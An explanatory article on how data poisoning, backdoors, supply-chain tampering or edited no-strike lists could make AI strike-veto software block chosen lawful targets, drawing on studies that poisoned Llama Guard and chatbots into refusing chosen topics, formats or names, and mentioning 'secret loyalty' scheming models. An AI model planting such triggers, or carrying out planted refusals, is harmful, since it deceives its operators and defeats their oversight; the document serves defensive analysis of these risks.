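# Backdoored machine vetoes: how a tampered safety check could block chosen military strikes

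## What is a machine veto, and what would it mean to compromise one?

A machine veto is an AI or software check that can stop a military strike ordered by a human but cannot order one itself. It is meant to protect people and places that the law of armed conflict shields from attack, such as hospitals, aid workers and soldiers who have surrendered. Researchers have proposed such checks since the 2000s, and armed forces now use software that performs part of this task by warning planners about civilians near a target. A check that can stop an unlawful strike can also stop a lawful one, so an adversary who controlled when it blocks strikes could use it to protect its own forces.

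Suppose a commander orders a strike on a mobile missile launcher in a depot at the edge of a town. Lawyers have reviewed the target, and the order falls within the rules of engagement, which tell a force when it may shoot. Just before release, software checks the surroundings for protected sites and reports a clinic 150 metres away. The strike stops, and the launcher drives off before anyone has looked into the warning. The clinic doesn't exist, and the software reported it because someone working for the other side had altered the underlying model months earlier to report a protected site whenever the target belonged to one missile brigade. The check still works correctly for every other target.

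Nobody has publicly documented a case like this one, but the example helps define three terms. A *false veto* is a block on a strike that was lawful and within the rules of engagement, whatever the cause. A *planted block* is a false veto that an adversary built into the system on purpose. The commander's side suffers *selective paralysis* when it cannot strike certain targets, or cannot strike at certain times, while everything else works normally.

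### Two published designs

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, developed the more ambitious of the two main designs in the late 2000s with US Army research money. He called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the part of an armed robot that chooses an action and the part that moves and fires. When the chosen action is to shoot, the governor turns sensor readings and map data into statements such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is close to a medical facility." It then checks those statements against two sets of encoded rules. The prohibitions come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement. The obligations, which state what the robot must attack, such as enemy convoys, come only from the rules of engagement.

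The robot may fire only if

- every prohibition is false of the situation,
- at least one obligation is true of it, and
- some combination of weapon and release point keeps the expected civilian harm within what the target's importance allows.

Arkin's prototype rated each target's importance from 1 to 5. A target rated 2 justified low collateral damage at most, and only a 5 justified high collateral damage, though these values were placeholders for a demonstration. In one simulated mission, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the shot under the rule against attacks near cultural landmarks and reported that rule as the reason. In another, a convoy stood between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi. The governor moved the release point of a 500-pound bomb so that the blast spared both buildings, and it permitted the strike despite a possible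 death in the taxi. The governor allows fire only when there is a positive reason for it, so it blocks by default when the evidence falls short. The scheme also depends on accurate target identification, which Arkin assumed would become possible.

Strictly, the governor restrains what a robot proposes, not what a person has ordered. *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (Galliott and Scholz, 2018) describes a design that fits the definition of a machine veto exactly. It is called minimally-just AI, or MinAI, and is an "elementary suppressor of human-generated lethal action". People choose the target and send its data to the weapon, whose sensors examine the target area on the way in. If the sensors detect an unexpected protected symbol such as a red cross, protected site or sign of surrender, the weapon abandons the order and follows a failsafe instruction.

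The word "unexpected" matters because a marking does not trigger an abort if the targeting staff already know about the marked building and have decided that attacking it is lawful. MinAI therefore never weighs civilian harm against military gain. Galliott and Scholz regard this as its main advantage over Arkin's governor, because reasoning about everything the law permits is prone to difficulty, while a short list of hard-coded prohibitions leaves much less to interpret. The short list also covers less. A crowd of unmarked civilians does not clearly fall under any item on it, even though one of the accidents Galliott and Scholz hope to prevent is a bomb hitting a passenger train on a bridge. The narrower design leaves fewer rules to tamper with, but it depends almost entirely on the software that recognises the symbols.

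### Where a veto can sit

Both designs place the check at the last moment before a weapon fires or hits. Software could also stop a strike at earlier stages, which is where existing software operates.

Early in the targeting process, staff confirm that a proposed target is what they think it is and that the law allows an attack on it. They follow rules in a 2016 US military manual that later appeared online, as Popular Science's *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online* reported. Much of this work now runs through the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that puts satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map and moves possible targets towards a decision. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the United States used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran. Harper's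 *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026) reported that more than 100,000 personnel were using it by September. Palantir's *Target Workbench* (2023), a brochure for its target-management software, describes warnings and configurable approvals for sensitive targets. The software routes approval requests to people, who grant or refuse them.

Next comes the collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the civilian harm a given weapon would do at a given spot. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out official US policy on it. The French joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), describes its own method as "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework", and so comes close to stating that the estimate is not a veto. AI is used at this stage too. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists collateral damage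 estimates among the tasks that tools in Maven perform or assist, with the degree of automation varying by task. The Pentagon's civilian-protection centre has also built a prototype assistant that, in an Army exercise, cut the time needed to assess the civilian environment by 97 percent. The same centre shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), which leaves fewer specialists to question such a tool's output.

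The no-strike check compares a target's surroundings with the no-strike list, a register of places that forces may not attack. A listed site near the target does not by itself forbid the strike. In its targeting doctrine, NATO (2016) asks for particular care in such cases. The United States entered a reservation even to that wording, arguing that the duty to limit collateral damage comes from proportionality (civilian harm must not be excessive for the military gain) and not from distinction (attacks may aim only at military objectives). Either way, a warning at this stage calls for human judgement.

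Palantir's Collateral Concern Check comes closest to the software in the missile-launcher case. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, the tool searches a circle around the proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and similar sites. The user sets the radius, the number of checks and the data sources, which always include the global no-strike list. Because that list can be out of date, Palantir wants to add newer data such as phone locations and social media posts. Its AI tools can flag civilians in such data for a user to confirm or reject. The company demonstrated the software in June 2025, and its engineers stressed that a trained officer makes the decision.

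The final abort on board the weapon is the least developed stage. Arkin's governor ran in simulation, and Communications of the ACM wrote that it was unclear when the Defense Department would use it, if ever. MinAI remains a proposal. Technology is not the only obstacle. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, noted that engineers can now wire autonomous weapons to try to avoid civilians. But Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* found no specific US requirement that targeting algorithms recognise aid workers, and proposed pass/fail tests to ensure that algorithms do not recommend strikes where protected emblems are present. In Australia, Athena AI (2023) markets advisory software meant to improve compliance with the law of armed conflict. According to the company's account in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Eyes at the Edge*, defence scientists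 tried the software in an exercise where civilians and protected persons changed roles, and it led to faster and more lawful decisions.

In 2026, the checks that forces are known to use are advisory, and the binding ones exist on paper or in prototypes. US commanders describe the arrangement the same way. In remarks broadcast in Democracy Now!'s *Speeding Up the "Kill Chain"*, Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the Iran campaign, said that humans would always make the final decisions, including on "what not to shoot". The main Pentagon directive in this area, 3000.09, focuses on autonomous weapons, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported a push in Congress to regulate planning aids as well.

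An advisory check can still work as a veto where a procedure requires someone to clear every warning, or where staff habitually stop when one appears. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) warns of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output even against contrary evidence. But the same article also describes commanders reportedly bypassing warnings about outdated intelligence before a missile hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab. The effect a planted warning could have in today's systems therefore depends heavily on the people reading it. A binding abort on the weapon would remove that dependence, because a sceptical officer could not override it and let the strike proceed.

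### Four causes of a false veto

When a check wrongly reports a protected site, the message on the screen may be the same whatever the cause. The most ordinary cause is unintended error. Models misread images. In early tests, according to Just Security, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. Records also go out of date. For the strike on a school in Minab, where at least 168 people died, US Central Command had reportedly drawn up the coordinates from old intelligence that did not show the school, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). In that case a missing entry allowed a strike, but the same kind of neglect can cause a false veto if a clinic closes, a militia moves into the building and the list still shows a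 clinic.

An enemy can deceive the software from outside by changing the scene in front of the sensor, for example by painting a red cross on an ammunition store or setting up a decoy. The software works as its makers intended but produces the wrong result. The evidence of the trick is in the open, where another sensor or an informant can find it.

An attacker who plants a backdoor does not have to fake anything at the target. A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a particular condition, called the trigger, is met. The trigger could be a name, a marking, a place or a date; in the missile-launcher case it was the identity of the brigade. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so it can pass ordinary tests. Laboratory experiments have produced selective blocking of this sort.

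A backdoor can get in through data poisoning or supply-chain tampering. Data poisoning means altering the training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. Supply-chain tampering means altering a component, a model, a dataset or an update before it reaches its user. The two overlap, since an attacker who poisons a dataset that a contractor later downloads has done both. Neither necessarily produces a backdoor. Crude poisoning may simply make a model worse at everything, and a check that blocks far too many strikes of every kind would soon attract attention. An intruder could also block a strike without a backdoor, by adding a fictitious clinic to the no-strike list. Anyone who opened the list could read that entry, whereas a behaviour that a model has learned is spread across its numerical weights, with no single entry to inspect.

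The remaining cause is a restriction that the supplier built in openly. CSIS reported, for example, that contract terms barred the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous lethal weapons, which led to a dispute with the Pentagon. Such a limit might frustrate a lawful operation just as a backdoor would, but the customer can know about it before the first mission.

### The reply to the objection that enemies will fool the veto

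Galliott and Scholz expected critics to say that enemies would turn MinAI against its users. For attacks on the weapon's sensors, they give two answers. If enemies damage the sensors in self-defence, they argue, nobody expects that behaviour from a humanitarian site, so the protection was not needed there anyway. If enemies do it to cause a humanitarian disaster, they commit a crime, and the disaster can happen only because the people who chose the target had already neglected its legal status. An air-defence battery next to a hospital may fire at an incoming missile without making the hospital any less protected, which weakens the first answer. More importantly, both answers concern an enemy who disables the veto, so neither covers a planted block, which leaves the veto running.

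Feigning protected status with a false emblem is perfidy, which international law prohibits. Targeting staff can check suspicious sites against Red Cross records, and wide-area surveillance may notice a new emblem when it appears. Once staff have identified a fake, the weapon no longer treats it as unexpected and will not abort because of it. Each abort also leaves a log for later review.

Galliott and Scholz then take up adversarial examples, images altered so that a machine misreads them while a person notices nothing odd. An enemy might paint a red cross that only the weapon's seeker can detect. One research team put markings resembling wear and tear on stop signs, and an image classifier misread every one as a 45-mph speed sign. Another team repeated the set-up with a detector, a network that must first find the sign in the scene, and it made no errors. The first team had skipped that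 step by cropping the pictures by hand. Galliott and Scholz conclude that it is difficult to conceive of a trick that works at every angle and range and in every light, but they add that the question needs more research. They also want the code and training images made public so that others can keep testing them. In *AI in Weapons*, a conference version of the argument, they say that exposure to countermeasures would harden the systems.

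All of this deals with deceived sensors, where an attacker shows the weapon something false and hopes that a sound model will misjudge it. A tampered model can block a strike even when the scene is entirely genuine. A planted report of a clinic is also unexpected by design, so it meets the condition for an abort rather than being filtered out. Some of the proposed defences would still help. A call to the Red Cross would expose a clinic that does not exist, provided that somebody doubts the report enough to make the call. The value of open training data is harder to judge, because it would let outsiders look for poisoned images but also give a poisoner one shared dataset through which to reach every country that uses it. The Just Security article warns that bad actors could poison training data to provoke public condemnation, presumably by causing strikes on protected people. It does not discuss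 poisoning that makes a weapon hold its fire.

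## Where could an attacker tamper with a veto?

A machine veto depends on parts from many organisations. In the missile-launcher case, one company may have collected and labelled the training images, another may have supplied the base model, and a contractor may have adapted that model to military use. The software runs on purchased chips, loads free software libraries, and uses lists and maps that other offices maintain. According to NCSC's *Managing Supply Chain Risk to Machine Learning*, a paper from the US counterintelligence centre, most deployments of machine learning rely heavily on outsourcing. An attacker needs to alter only one of these parts to make the check report a clinic that isn't there.

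The best part to tamper with depends on the effect the attacker wants. In *AI Integrity*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish model sabotage from model subversion. Sabotage makes a model less accurate, less reliable or slower. Subversion makes it advance the attacker's interests through a steady political bias, a backdoor, or a "secret loyalty", meaning that the model schemes for the attacker without needing a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne judge that models are not yet capable of secret loyalty but may be soon. A planted block requires only an ordinary backdoor. It resembles one of their examples, a drone that behaves normally in tests but fails to engage targets carrying an enemy's marker.

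The distinction between sabotage and a backdoor matters mainly for detection. Performance monitoring tends to reveal sabotage, while a backdoor can stay dormant through testing. But both terms describe changes to the model, and a commander sees only that a strike did not happen. Neither term covers a false entry in a no-strike list, which leaves the model unchanged.

NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* distinguishes more kinds of model poisoning and links each risk to a catalogue of attacks kept by NIST, the US standards institute. Besides general degradation and backdoors, it lists targeted poisoning, which biases a model or degrades its handling of one category of data. Targeted poisoning could make a veto block selectively without any trigger, for example by causing it to misjudge every scene that contains a certain type of radar.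 That would be easier to catch than a backdoor, because any test that included the radar would show the fault.

The table lists where an attacker could interfere. Nobody has published an experiment on a real strike veto, so several entries, especially those on retraining, are inferences from how such systems work.

| Entry point | Access needed | Selective? | Survives retraining? | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
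| Training data and labels | Public web pages, or a data contractor | Yes | Yes, if the bad examples stay in the dataset | The examples, if anyone kept them |
| Base model | The supplier, or a model-sharing site | Yes | Uncertain; clean training may weaken it | Little that the buyer can see |
| Fine-tuning | Usually an insider or contractor | Yes | Yes, if the same data goes in again | A dataset small enough to examine |
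| Updates | The build or delivery channel | Yes | Until a genuine version replaces it | A mismatched checksum, unless the attacker acted before signing |
| Libraries and conversion | A software package, or the machine that converts the model | Yes | Yes, because the code sits outside the model | Code that a reviewer can read |
| Hardware | The manufacturer, repairer or firmware supplier | With difficulty | Yes | Altered firmware or a physical difference |
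| Lists, maps and thresholds | An editing account, or a source that feeds the list | Yes, by place or class of target | Yes, because the model plays no part | A readable entry, and an edit log if one exists |

### Training data and the 250-document study

Public training data is the only entry point that an outsider can reach without breaking into anything, because developers of large language models gather text from the open web, where anyone can publish. The best evidence on how much bad text an attacker would need comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In earlier experiments, researchers had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1 percent. On that assumption, larger models should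 be harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough instead.

They trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They used about 20 tokens, or word fragments, per parameter, so the largest model's dataset was over 20 times the size of the smallest's. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data for each combination and trained each version three times, for 72 models in all.

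The team planted a harmless behaviour in which the model was meant to write gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared and write normally otherwise. They measured the effect by perplexity, roughly how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as visible breakdown. With 250 documents, the rise was more than 200 at the end of training for models of every size, though those documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's. The attack failed with 100 documents.

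Two further sets of experiments gave similar results. An existing model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, and it rarely switched for similar phrases. The team then poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers adapt a trained model to a task. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, learned to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. The attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, even when the clean examples grew from 1,000 to 100,000.

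The implications for a strike veto are much less clear. Gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a targeting officer would notice it on screen. A planted block has to produce a believable warning about the right target. Anthropic notes in its account of the study that earlier work found complex behaviours harder to plant, and that nobody knows whether the same small number of documents would be enough for them or for larger models. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a few documents could poison language models of any size, but tests on models of up to 13 billion parameters cannot support a claim that broad.

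The study bears most directly on checks built on a commercial language model, such as a tool that reads reports and flags civilians near a target. A model that recognises red crosses from the air learns instead from images, probably from a closed and fairly small collection. Needing only a fixed number of poisoned items helps an attacker mainly when the dataset is enormous. Among billions of web pages, 250 documents are a tiny share, but 250 images would be 5 percent of a curated set of 5,000 drone images. Anthropic also argues that the number of documents never limited attackers much, and that their main difficulty was getting any particular document into the training set.

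At least one person has tampered with a model's training data outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne recount that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, working alone, put malicious text in public code repositories that later went into the training of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. The text let users get past the model's safety limits, but nobody has shown the same method making a model refuse chosen military targets.

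To tamper with closed military imagery, the attacker would need someone at the organisation that collects or labels it. A false label doesn't change the picture, so an inspector who looks only at the pictures finds nothing wrong. Retraining doesn't help while the bad examples remain in the archive, because the new model learns from them too.

### Base models, fine-tuning and updates

A buyer who starts from someone else's model inherits whatever it has learned, usually without seeing the training data. *AI Data Security* (2025), from the US National Security Agency and its partners, advises buyers to obtain assurances from the developer, including a certificate that the training data contained no known compromised material. Such a certificate offers limited protection, because a developer who hasn't noticed that a model was poisoned can honestly sign it.

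A checksum has a similar weakness. It is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. A matching checksum shows that the buyer has the file the supplier published. If the supplier unknowingly published a poisoned model, the checksum still matches.

The buyer's own training might weaken an inherited backdoor. When Souly and colleagues trained their language-switching model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the backdoor slowly faded, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They did not test whether their backdoors survive the full training that turns a raw model into a finished assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. NCSC-NZ and its partners list fine-tuning and pruning (removing some of a model's internal connections) among the ways to disrupt malicious changes, though these often reduce performance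 somewhat. A buyer who does either lowers the risk by an unknown amount.

An attacker could also tamper with fine-tuning, the stage at which a general model would probably learn what a protected site looks like and when to warn about one. The data mostly comes from private sources, so an attacker usually needs an insider. Banerjee and Aarne think an insider would have better odds than an outsider who scatters text across the web in the hope that it ends up in the training data, because the insider can study the filters and design examples to pass them. They also suspect that companies vet fine-tuning data less strictly than web data.

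These datasets are small enough to search, and in a simple attack the trigger appears in the examples in plain text. More recent attacks are harder to find by searching the data. In one called Phantom Transfer, a language model used to inspect the data failed to filter out the poisoned examples even when researchers gave it an exact description of the attack. In another experiment that Banerjee and Aarne cite, neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appeared in the data, and the model learned both by generalising.

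An update can change a veto that passed every test on delivery. Banerjee and Aarne worry in particular about model swaps, in which an attacker trains a poisoned copy elsewhere and replaces the genuine model with it. Cruder tampering with a model's weights is easier to detect, since deleted weights show up as zeros and random noise causes a sudden jump in errors compared with the saved training records. A careful swap may leave neither sign. They favour signing the model at every stage of development and checking the signature at the next. This stops someone who intercepts a delivery, but not someone who gets into the build system before the model is signed, as states have already done with ordinary software.

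### Software and hardware around the model

A model travels from its developer to the machine where it will run as a file, and some file formats can carry code as well as the model's weights. NCSC-NZ and its partners warn that attackers can add code that runs when somebody loads the file. Research from 2025 found that malicious model files were still getting past security checks and onto popular sharing sites. In 2024, attackers compromised a published AI library, and its users unknowingly installed software that mined cryptocurrency.

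Neither case involved targeting software, but code alongside a model could in principle change the model's answer before it reaches the screen. Retraining the model would not remove that code, but reviewers know how to examine code. File formats that store only weights block much of this route, and the agencies say these formats rarely have significant drawbacks.

An attacker could tamper with a model during conversion. Engineers may have to shrink or reformat the model to fit the small processor on board a weapon. The converted file has a different checksum from the original, so the original's checksum can't be used to verify it. Somebody has to sign the converted file too, and has to trust the machine that produced it.

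Hardware is a less likely place for a planted block. NCSC-NZ and its partners consider most hardware risks to be the same as for any computer, with extra exposure from the drivers and firmware of AI chips. A chip processes streams of numbers and can't easily distinguish one missile brigade from another, so tampering with it could more easily disable the whole check than block chosen strikes. Altered firmware could do more, but signed firmware and a verified start-up process make it harder to install. A malicious hardware change would, however, remain in place when the model is replaced.

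### Lists, maps and thresholds

An attacker can also block a strike at a chosen site without changing the model or the software, by adding a fictitious clinic there to the no-strike list. Palantir's Collateral Concern Check always consults that list, so it would report the clinic every time while working as designed.

Tampering with the list or map requires an editing account, stolen or legitimate, or influence over a source of its entries. It requires no knowledge of machine learning. Palantir's plan to add phone locations and social media posts could give attackers more opportunities, because outsiders can fake those without an account on any military system.

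An attacker could also change a threshold. Suppose the software scores each image from 0 to 1 for the presence of a red cross and blocks the strike above 0.9. Lowering the limit to 0.3 would block many more strikes without changing the model or its scores. Widening the search radius has a similar effect. A radius of 100 metres covers about 3 hectares and one of 300 metres about 28, so in an evenly built-up town the software would find roughly nine times as many protected sites. In Arkin's prototype, the equivalent setting was the importance rating. Changing a target type's rating from 5 to 2 would have made the governor block any strike on it that risked more than low collateral damage.

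These changes are less precise than a backdoor. A list entry protects a place, so it would shield a fixed bunker well but would stop protecting a mobile launcher once it moved. A backdoor that responds to the brigade's identity would protect the brigade wherever it went. Changing a threshold affects every target it applies to, and the resulting rise in the block rate might attract attention.

They are also easier to find, since people can read a false entry and check it. The NSA and its partners recommend that whoever revises a dataset sign the revision, and that organisations keep the history in a record that users can add to but not delete from. For a no-strike list, this would tie each false entry to an account, but it would not show that the entry was false, and the account might be stolen. A changed threshold is harder to judge than an invented clinic on the list, because there is no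 physical site to compare it with, and a stricter setting may look like a policy decision.

A tampered entry that is easy to find may still go unnoticed if nobody looks for it. The strike on the school in Minab reportedly relied on old intelligence that nobody had corrected. An attacker who needs to protect one site for one night may not care if an auditor finds the entry a month later. But an attacker who wants to disable a veto at the start of a future war has more reason to accept the effort and uncertainty of a backdoor.

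### Official guidance

The number of US rules relevant to such tampering has grown since 2025, though most address AI in general. The newest is a procurement clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), it requires suppliers of language models to report model changes and security incidents, and to pass certain duties on to subcontractors. Buyers need this kind of information to spot a suspicious update, but the clause covers purchases by the General Services Administration, the government's civilian buying agency, not the Pentagon's own contracts.

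The Pentagon's latest instruction on software took effect on 8 September. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, the instruction treats AI-written code as unverified and requires a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. Development teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to produce or test software.

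In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system that US forces depend on. It also gave officials 120 days to draw up baseline security practices and standard testing methods for review.

The joint supply-chain guidance is the most practical of these documents. ASD's ACSC (2025), Australia's cyber security centre, first published it in October 2025, and the NSA lists its own release under 13 March 2026. Agencies in Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea and Britain co-signed it. The agencies recommend isolating and testing outside data before use, keeping a register of approved model versions, and demanding an "AI bill of materials", a list of a system's components and data sources.

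Congress addressed AI tampering in the annual defence authorisation act of December 2025. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires a department-wide policy against threats including model tampering and supply-chain attacks. US Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a security framework for AI contractors that covers data poisoning, counterfeit parts and insider threats. Its definition of the technology to be protected names source code, model weights, training data and evaluation software, but not the lists and settings that a system consults in use, although a broad reading of "all associated components" might include them. The first status report on the framework was due in mid-June 2026. That deadline had passed when the Washington Examiner published the opinion piece *Binders won't stop bullets* in July.

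The department's main technical reference is still its AI cybersecurity guide of July 2025. In it, the DoD (2025) told its organisations to protect the integrity of both the data that trains AI systems and the data that goes into them in use, which on its face would include a no-strike list. The guide does not apply retroactively to systems already in operation. The DoD asks organisations to apply it when they upgrade such systems, where feasible, and during annual reviews, so a check already in service may have gone some time before anyone examined it by these standards.

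## How can a veto be made to block only chosen targets or moments?

To protect one missile brigade, an attacker needs access to the model's training set or to an update. The tampered model must also keep making its usual decisions about everything else.

Let x be a proposed strike, and let V₀(x) be the decision an honest veto would make about it. V(x) is the tampered veto's decision about the same strike. T(x) equals 1 when the strike contains the trigger and 0 when it doesn't. The attacker wants to satisfy two conditions:

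- when T(x) = 0, V(x) equals V₀(x) as often as possible, and
- when T(x) = 1, V(x) is "block" with a probability close to 1.

In the missile-launcher case, T(x) is 1 whenever the launcher belongs to the chosen brigade. An untampered veto would have blocked some of those strikes anyway, for example because a real clinic stood nearby. Only the blocks on the other strikes count as planted.

Researchers score backdoors on the same two conditions, usually with two measures described in the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model still gets right, and attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the attacker's chosen answer.

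A single set of weights has to satisfy both conditions. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, describe the attacker as looking for the weights that make this sum as small as possible, averaged over the training examples:

L_clean + λ × L_backdoor

L_clean measures how far the model's answers stray from the correct ones on ordinary examples, and L_backdoor measures how far they stray from the attacker's chosen answer when the trigger is present. λ sets the balance between them. If λ is too small, the backdoor becomes unreliable, and if it is too large, ordinary performance suffers and the buyer may notice during acceptance tests. An attacker who only poisons data can't set λ, because the developer runs the training, but adding more poisoned examples has much the same effect as raising it.

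*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists keeping accidental activations rare as a further aim. Strictly, the first condition covers this, but it deserves separate attention because backdoors in experiments often activate on inputs that merely resemble the trigger.

### How an irrelevant feature becomes a sign of danger

A training label gives the right answer for an example but not the reason for it. Training adjusts the model's weights until its answers match the labels, so the model can learn to rely on any feature that predicts them. Researchers call this shortcut learning.

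Suppose a developer trains a veto on 10,000 aerial scenes, and a certain type of radar appears in 60 of them. An attacker has changed the labels so that all 60 read "protected site present". Nothing in the dataset shows that the radar and protected sites are unrelated, so the model can lower its error by treating the radar as a sign of a protected site.

If the archive also held 240 genuine scenes with the same radar and no protected site, only 60 of the 300 scenes showing the radar would carry the label, and the model would make more mistakes by relying on the radar. A developer can therefore make this kind of poisoning harder by collecting many genuine pictures of enemy equipment. An attacker can more easily use a feature to trigger false warnings if it is rare in the genuine data.

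Shortcuts also arise by accident. If every photograph of a field hospital in the archive came from a desert, the model might learn to associate sand with hospitals and block too many strikes there. Nobody would have planted these false vetoes, but the model would have learned them the same way it learns a planted block.

### False alarms in a text guard

The experiment closest to a planted block used text. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, tampered with Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model from Meta. It labels each request to a chatbot safe or unsafe, so that the service can refuse the unsafe ones. It can stop a request but can't make one, just as a machine veto can stop a strike but can't start one.

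Companies retrain such guards when users find new ways around them. Huang and colleagues simulated a round of retraining with 6,000 examples, half of them attacks on chatbots and half ordinary requests. Up to 1 percent of the examples, or about 60, were harmless text that they had labelled "unsafe". They did not change the 3,000 examples labelled safe.

The aim of the first experiment was to make the guard block one academic subject, using questions from a standard set of exams. After poisoning, the guard raised false alarms on 98 percent of questions in professional law, 96 percent in econometrics, 75 percent in international law, 73 percent in machine learning and 47 percent in high-school biology. The false-alarm rate averaged 77.8 percent on the targeted subjects and 4.7 percent on the others. Without the poison, the guard raised almost no false alarms on any of these questions.

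The guards' precision varied widely. The guard targeting professional law wrongly blocked 8 to 28 percent of questions in international law, the most closely related subject, and at most 10 percent in unrelated subjects. The guard targeting econometrics also blocked many questions in other quantitative subjects.

Another test used a trigger that did not depend on the text's meaning. Huang and colleagues wrote the same exam questions in several formats and targeted JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs. The poisoned guard blocked every question in JSON and about 1 percent of the same questions in plain text. It also blocked 98 percent of JSON questions from a different exam, so it had learned the format rather than the particular questions.

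Huang and colleagues also tried to make the guard block harmless requests that mention ChatGPT while allowing those that mention a rival such as Claude. According to their main text, the guard wrongly blocked 98 percent of the ChatGPT requests and 19 percent of the Claude requests, but a chart caption gives 95 percent for ChatGPT and under 12 percent for the rivals. They don't explain the difference, but they do report that changing one training setting raised both the success rate and the spillover to other names, so the figures may come from different runs. In both sets of figures, the guard blocked requests mentioning ChatGPT far more often than the others, but it still blocked a noticeable share of requests about similar products.

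For a strike veto, even a small spillover could matter, because most strikes would not involve the protected target. Suppose a veto had the average rates from the exam subjects, and a force proposed 1,000 lawful strikes in a month, 20 of them on the missile brigade. The veto would wrongly block about 16 of those 20 and about 46 of the other 980, so roughly three quarters of the false vetoes would fall on targets the attacker did not care about. The name experiments had less spillover. The poisoned guards raised false alarms on less than 1 percent of ordinary chats, and the spillover fell mainly on requests about similar products. For a veto, it would probably fall on strikes against other brigades with the same launcher.

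Huang and colleagues argue that the narrower the target, the less likely the operator is to notice. They also tried a broad attack on ordinary requests of all kinds. With 5 percent of the data poisoned, the guard blocked 39 to 50 percent of these requests, compared with 0.8 to 3.2 percent for a clean guard. No operator could overlook that many false alarms, but an operator may respond by making the guard less strict, which lets more real attacks through. A commander who lost patience with a veto might also loosen it, and civilians would be harmed as a result.

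In one test, Huang and colleagues cut false alarms on professional law from 98 percent to 0 by replacing the model that prepares the training examples with one that is harder to manipulate. This kept the poison out of the training set, so the result doesn't show how to repair a guard that has already learned from it. They also caution that their attacks were fixed and handwritten, and that an attacker who adapted to the defence could do considerably better.

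### Models that refuse a chosen topic

In 2024, researchers writing about planted false alarms mostly aimed to block everything. *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2025), which first appeared in 2024, treated the false alarms of safety filters as a way to deny people a service, and its formal goal was a filter that rejects every safe request. Fine-tuning on 20 bad examples made a ChatGPT model refuse 78 percent of requests. The paper also described a backdoored version, much closer to a planted block, in which the model refuses only when a certain sentence is present.

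Later work made the refusals selective by topic. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) used language models that answer questions themselves, with no separate guard. Developers train such models to refuse harmful requests, and the team extended those refusals to harmless topics. In the main test, they fine-tuned four older open models on 10,000 examples, of which 1,200 were refusals to answer harmless questions about a chosen group or from a chosen kind of user. The targets were men, the Democratic Party, gamers and lawyers. The models then refused roughly 88 to 90 percent of requests in the targeted categories and about 2 percent on other topics.

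The main test poisoned 12 percent of the data, far more than *Rapid Poison* did. With 2 percent poisoned, Llama 2 refused 68 percent of the targeted requests and the newer Llama 3.1 8B refused about 72 percent. The two studies used different models, targets and training methods, so their results don't show that a guard is easier to poison than a chatbot. In both studies, though, a small share of bad examples made a model reject most requests of one kind.

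Al Mamun and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why refusals may be easier to plant than other backdoors. A model with safety training can already refuse requests, so the attacker only has to widen the range it refuses, which changes the weights less than training it to do something new. Because developers train a machine veto to block, making it block one more kind of target likewise requires a smaller change than giving it a new behavior.

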